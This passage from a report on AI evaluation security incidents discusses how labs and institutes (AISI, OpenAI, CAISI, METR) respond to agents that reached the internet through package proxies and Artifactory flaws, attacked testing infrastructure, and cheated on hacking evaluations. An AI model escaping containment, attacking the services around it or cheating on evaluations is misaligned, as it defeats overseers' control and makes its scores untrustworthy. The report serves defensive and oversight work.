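- Assume when designing a test that a capable model may go beyond its task, and limit in advance what it could do.

AISI is also adding checks that each task is correctly specified and can be solved in the intended way, which would help with both the impossible tasks and containment. It published an update on its security changes and remaining work on 1 October, and its view of the technical practices AI developers most urgently need on 12 October.

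The advice about internet access would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the agents had no direct access. A tester who follows it also has to treat every package proxy and scoring server as a possible connection to the internet. Of the published measures, OpenAI's planned testing of its supporting services and Anthropic's trial escapes come closest to addressing a flaw like those in Artifactory.

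OpenAI also expects on-call staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alarm from its monitors is false. Under that rule, staff should have stopped the test after the alert of 27 June, provided somebody had classed it as severe.

Before the July incidents, CAISI built a tool that searches old evaluation records for cheating, and it published examples of what it had found. Other evaluators seem to need such a tool too, because in July AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. These searches can identify scores that a laboratory ought to withdraw, but they depend on complete records and come too late to protect anyone outside the test.

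METR has asked for independent investigations of serious incidents, with enough access to find the cause. The Decoder reports that this includes searching the training data for similar behaviour and, for the most thorough investigations, removing parts of that data to see how the model changes. These requests are mostly about why a model misbehaves. To examine the services around the agent, an investigator would need different evidence, such as server logs, version histories and patch installation dates.

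METR and Redwood's review at OpenAI did not cover the attacks on the company's own infrastructure or its plans for repairing it, according to their report, which beSpacific (2026) reproduces in part.
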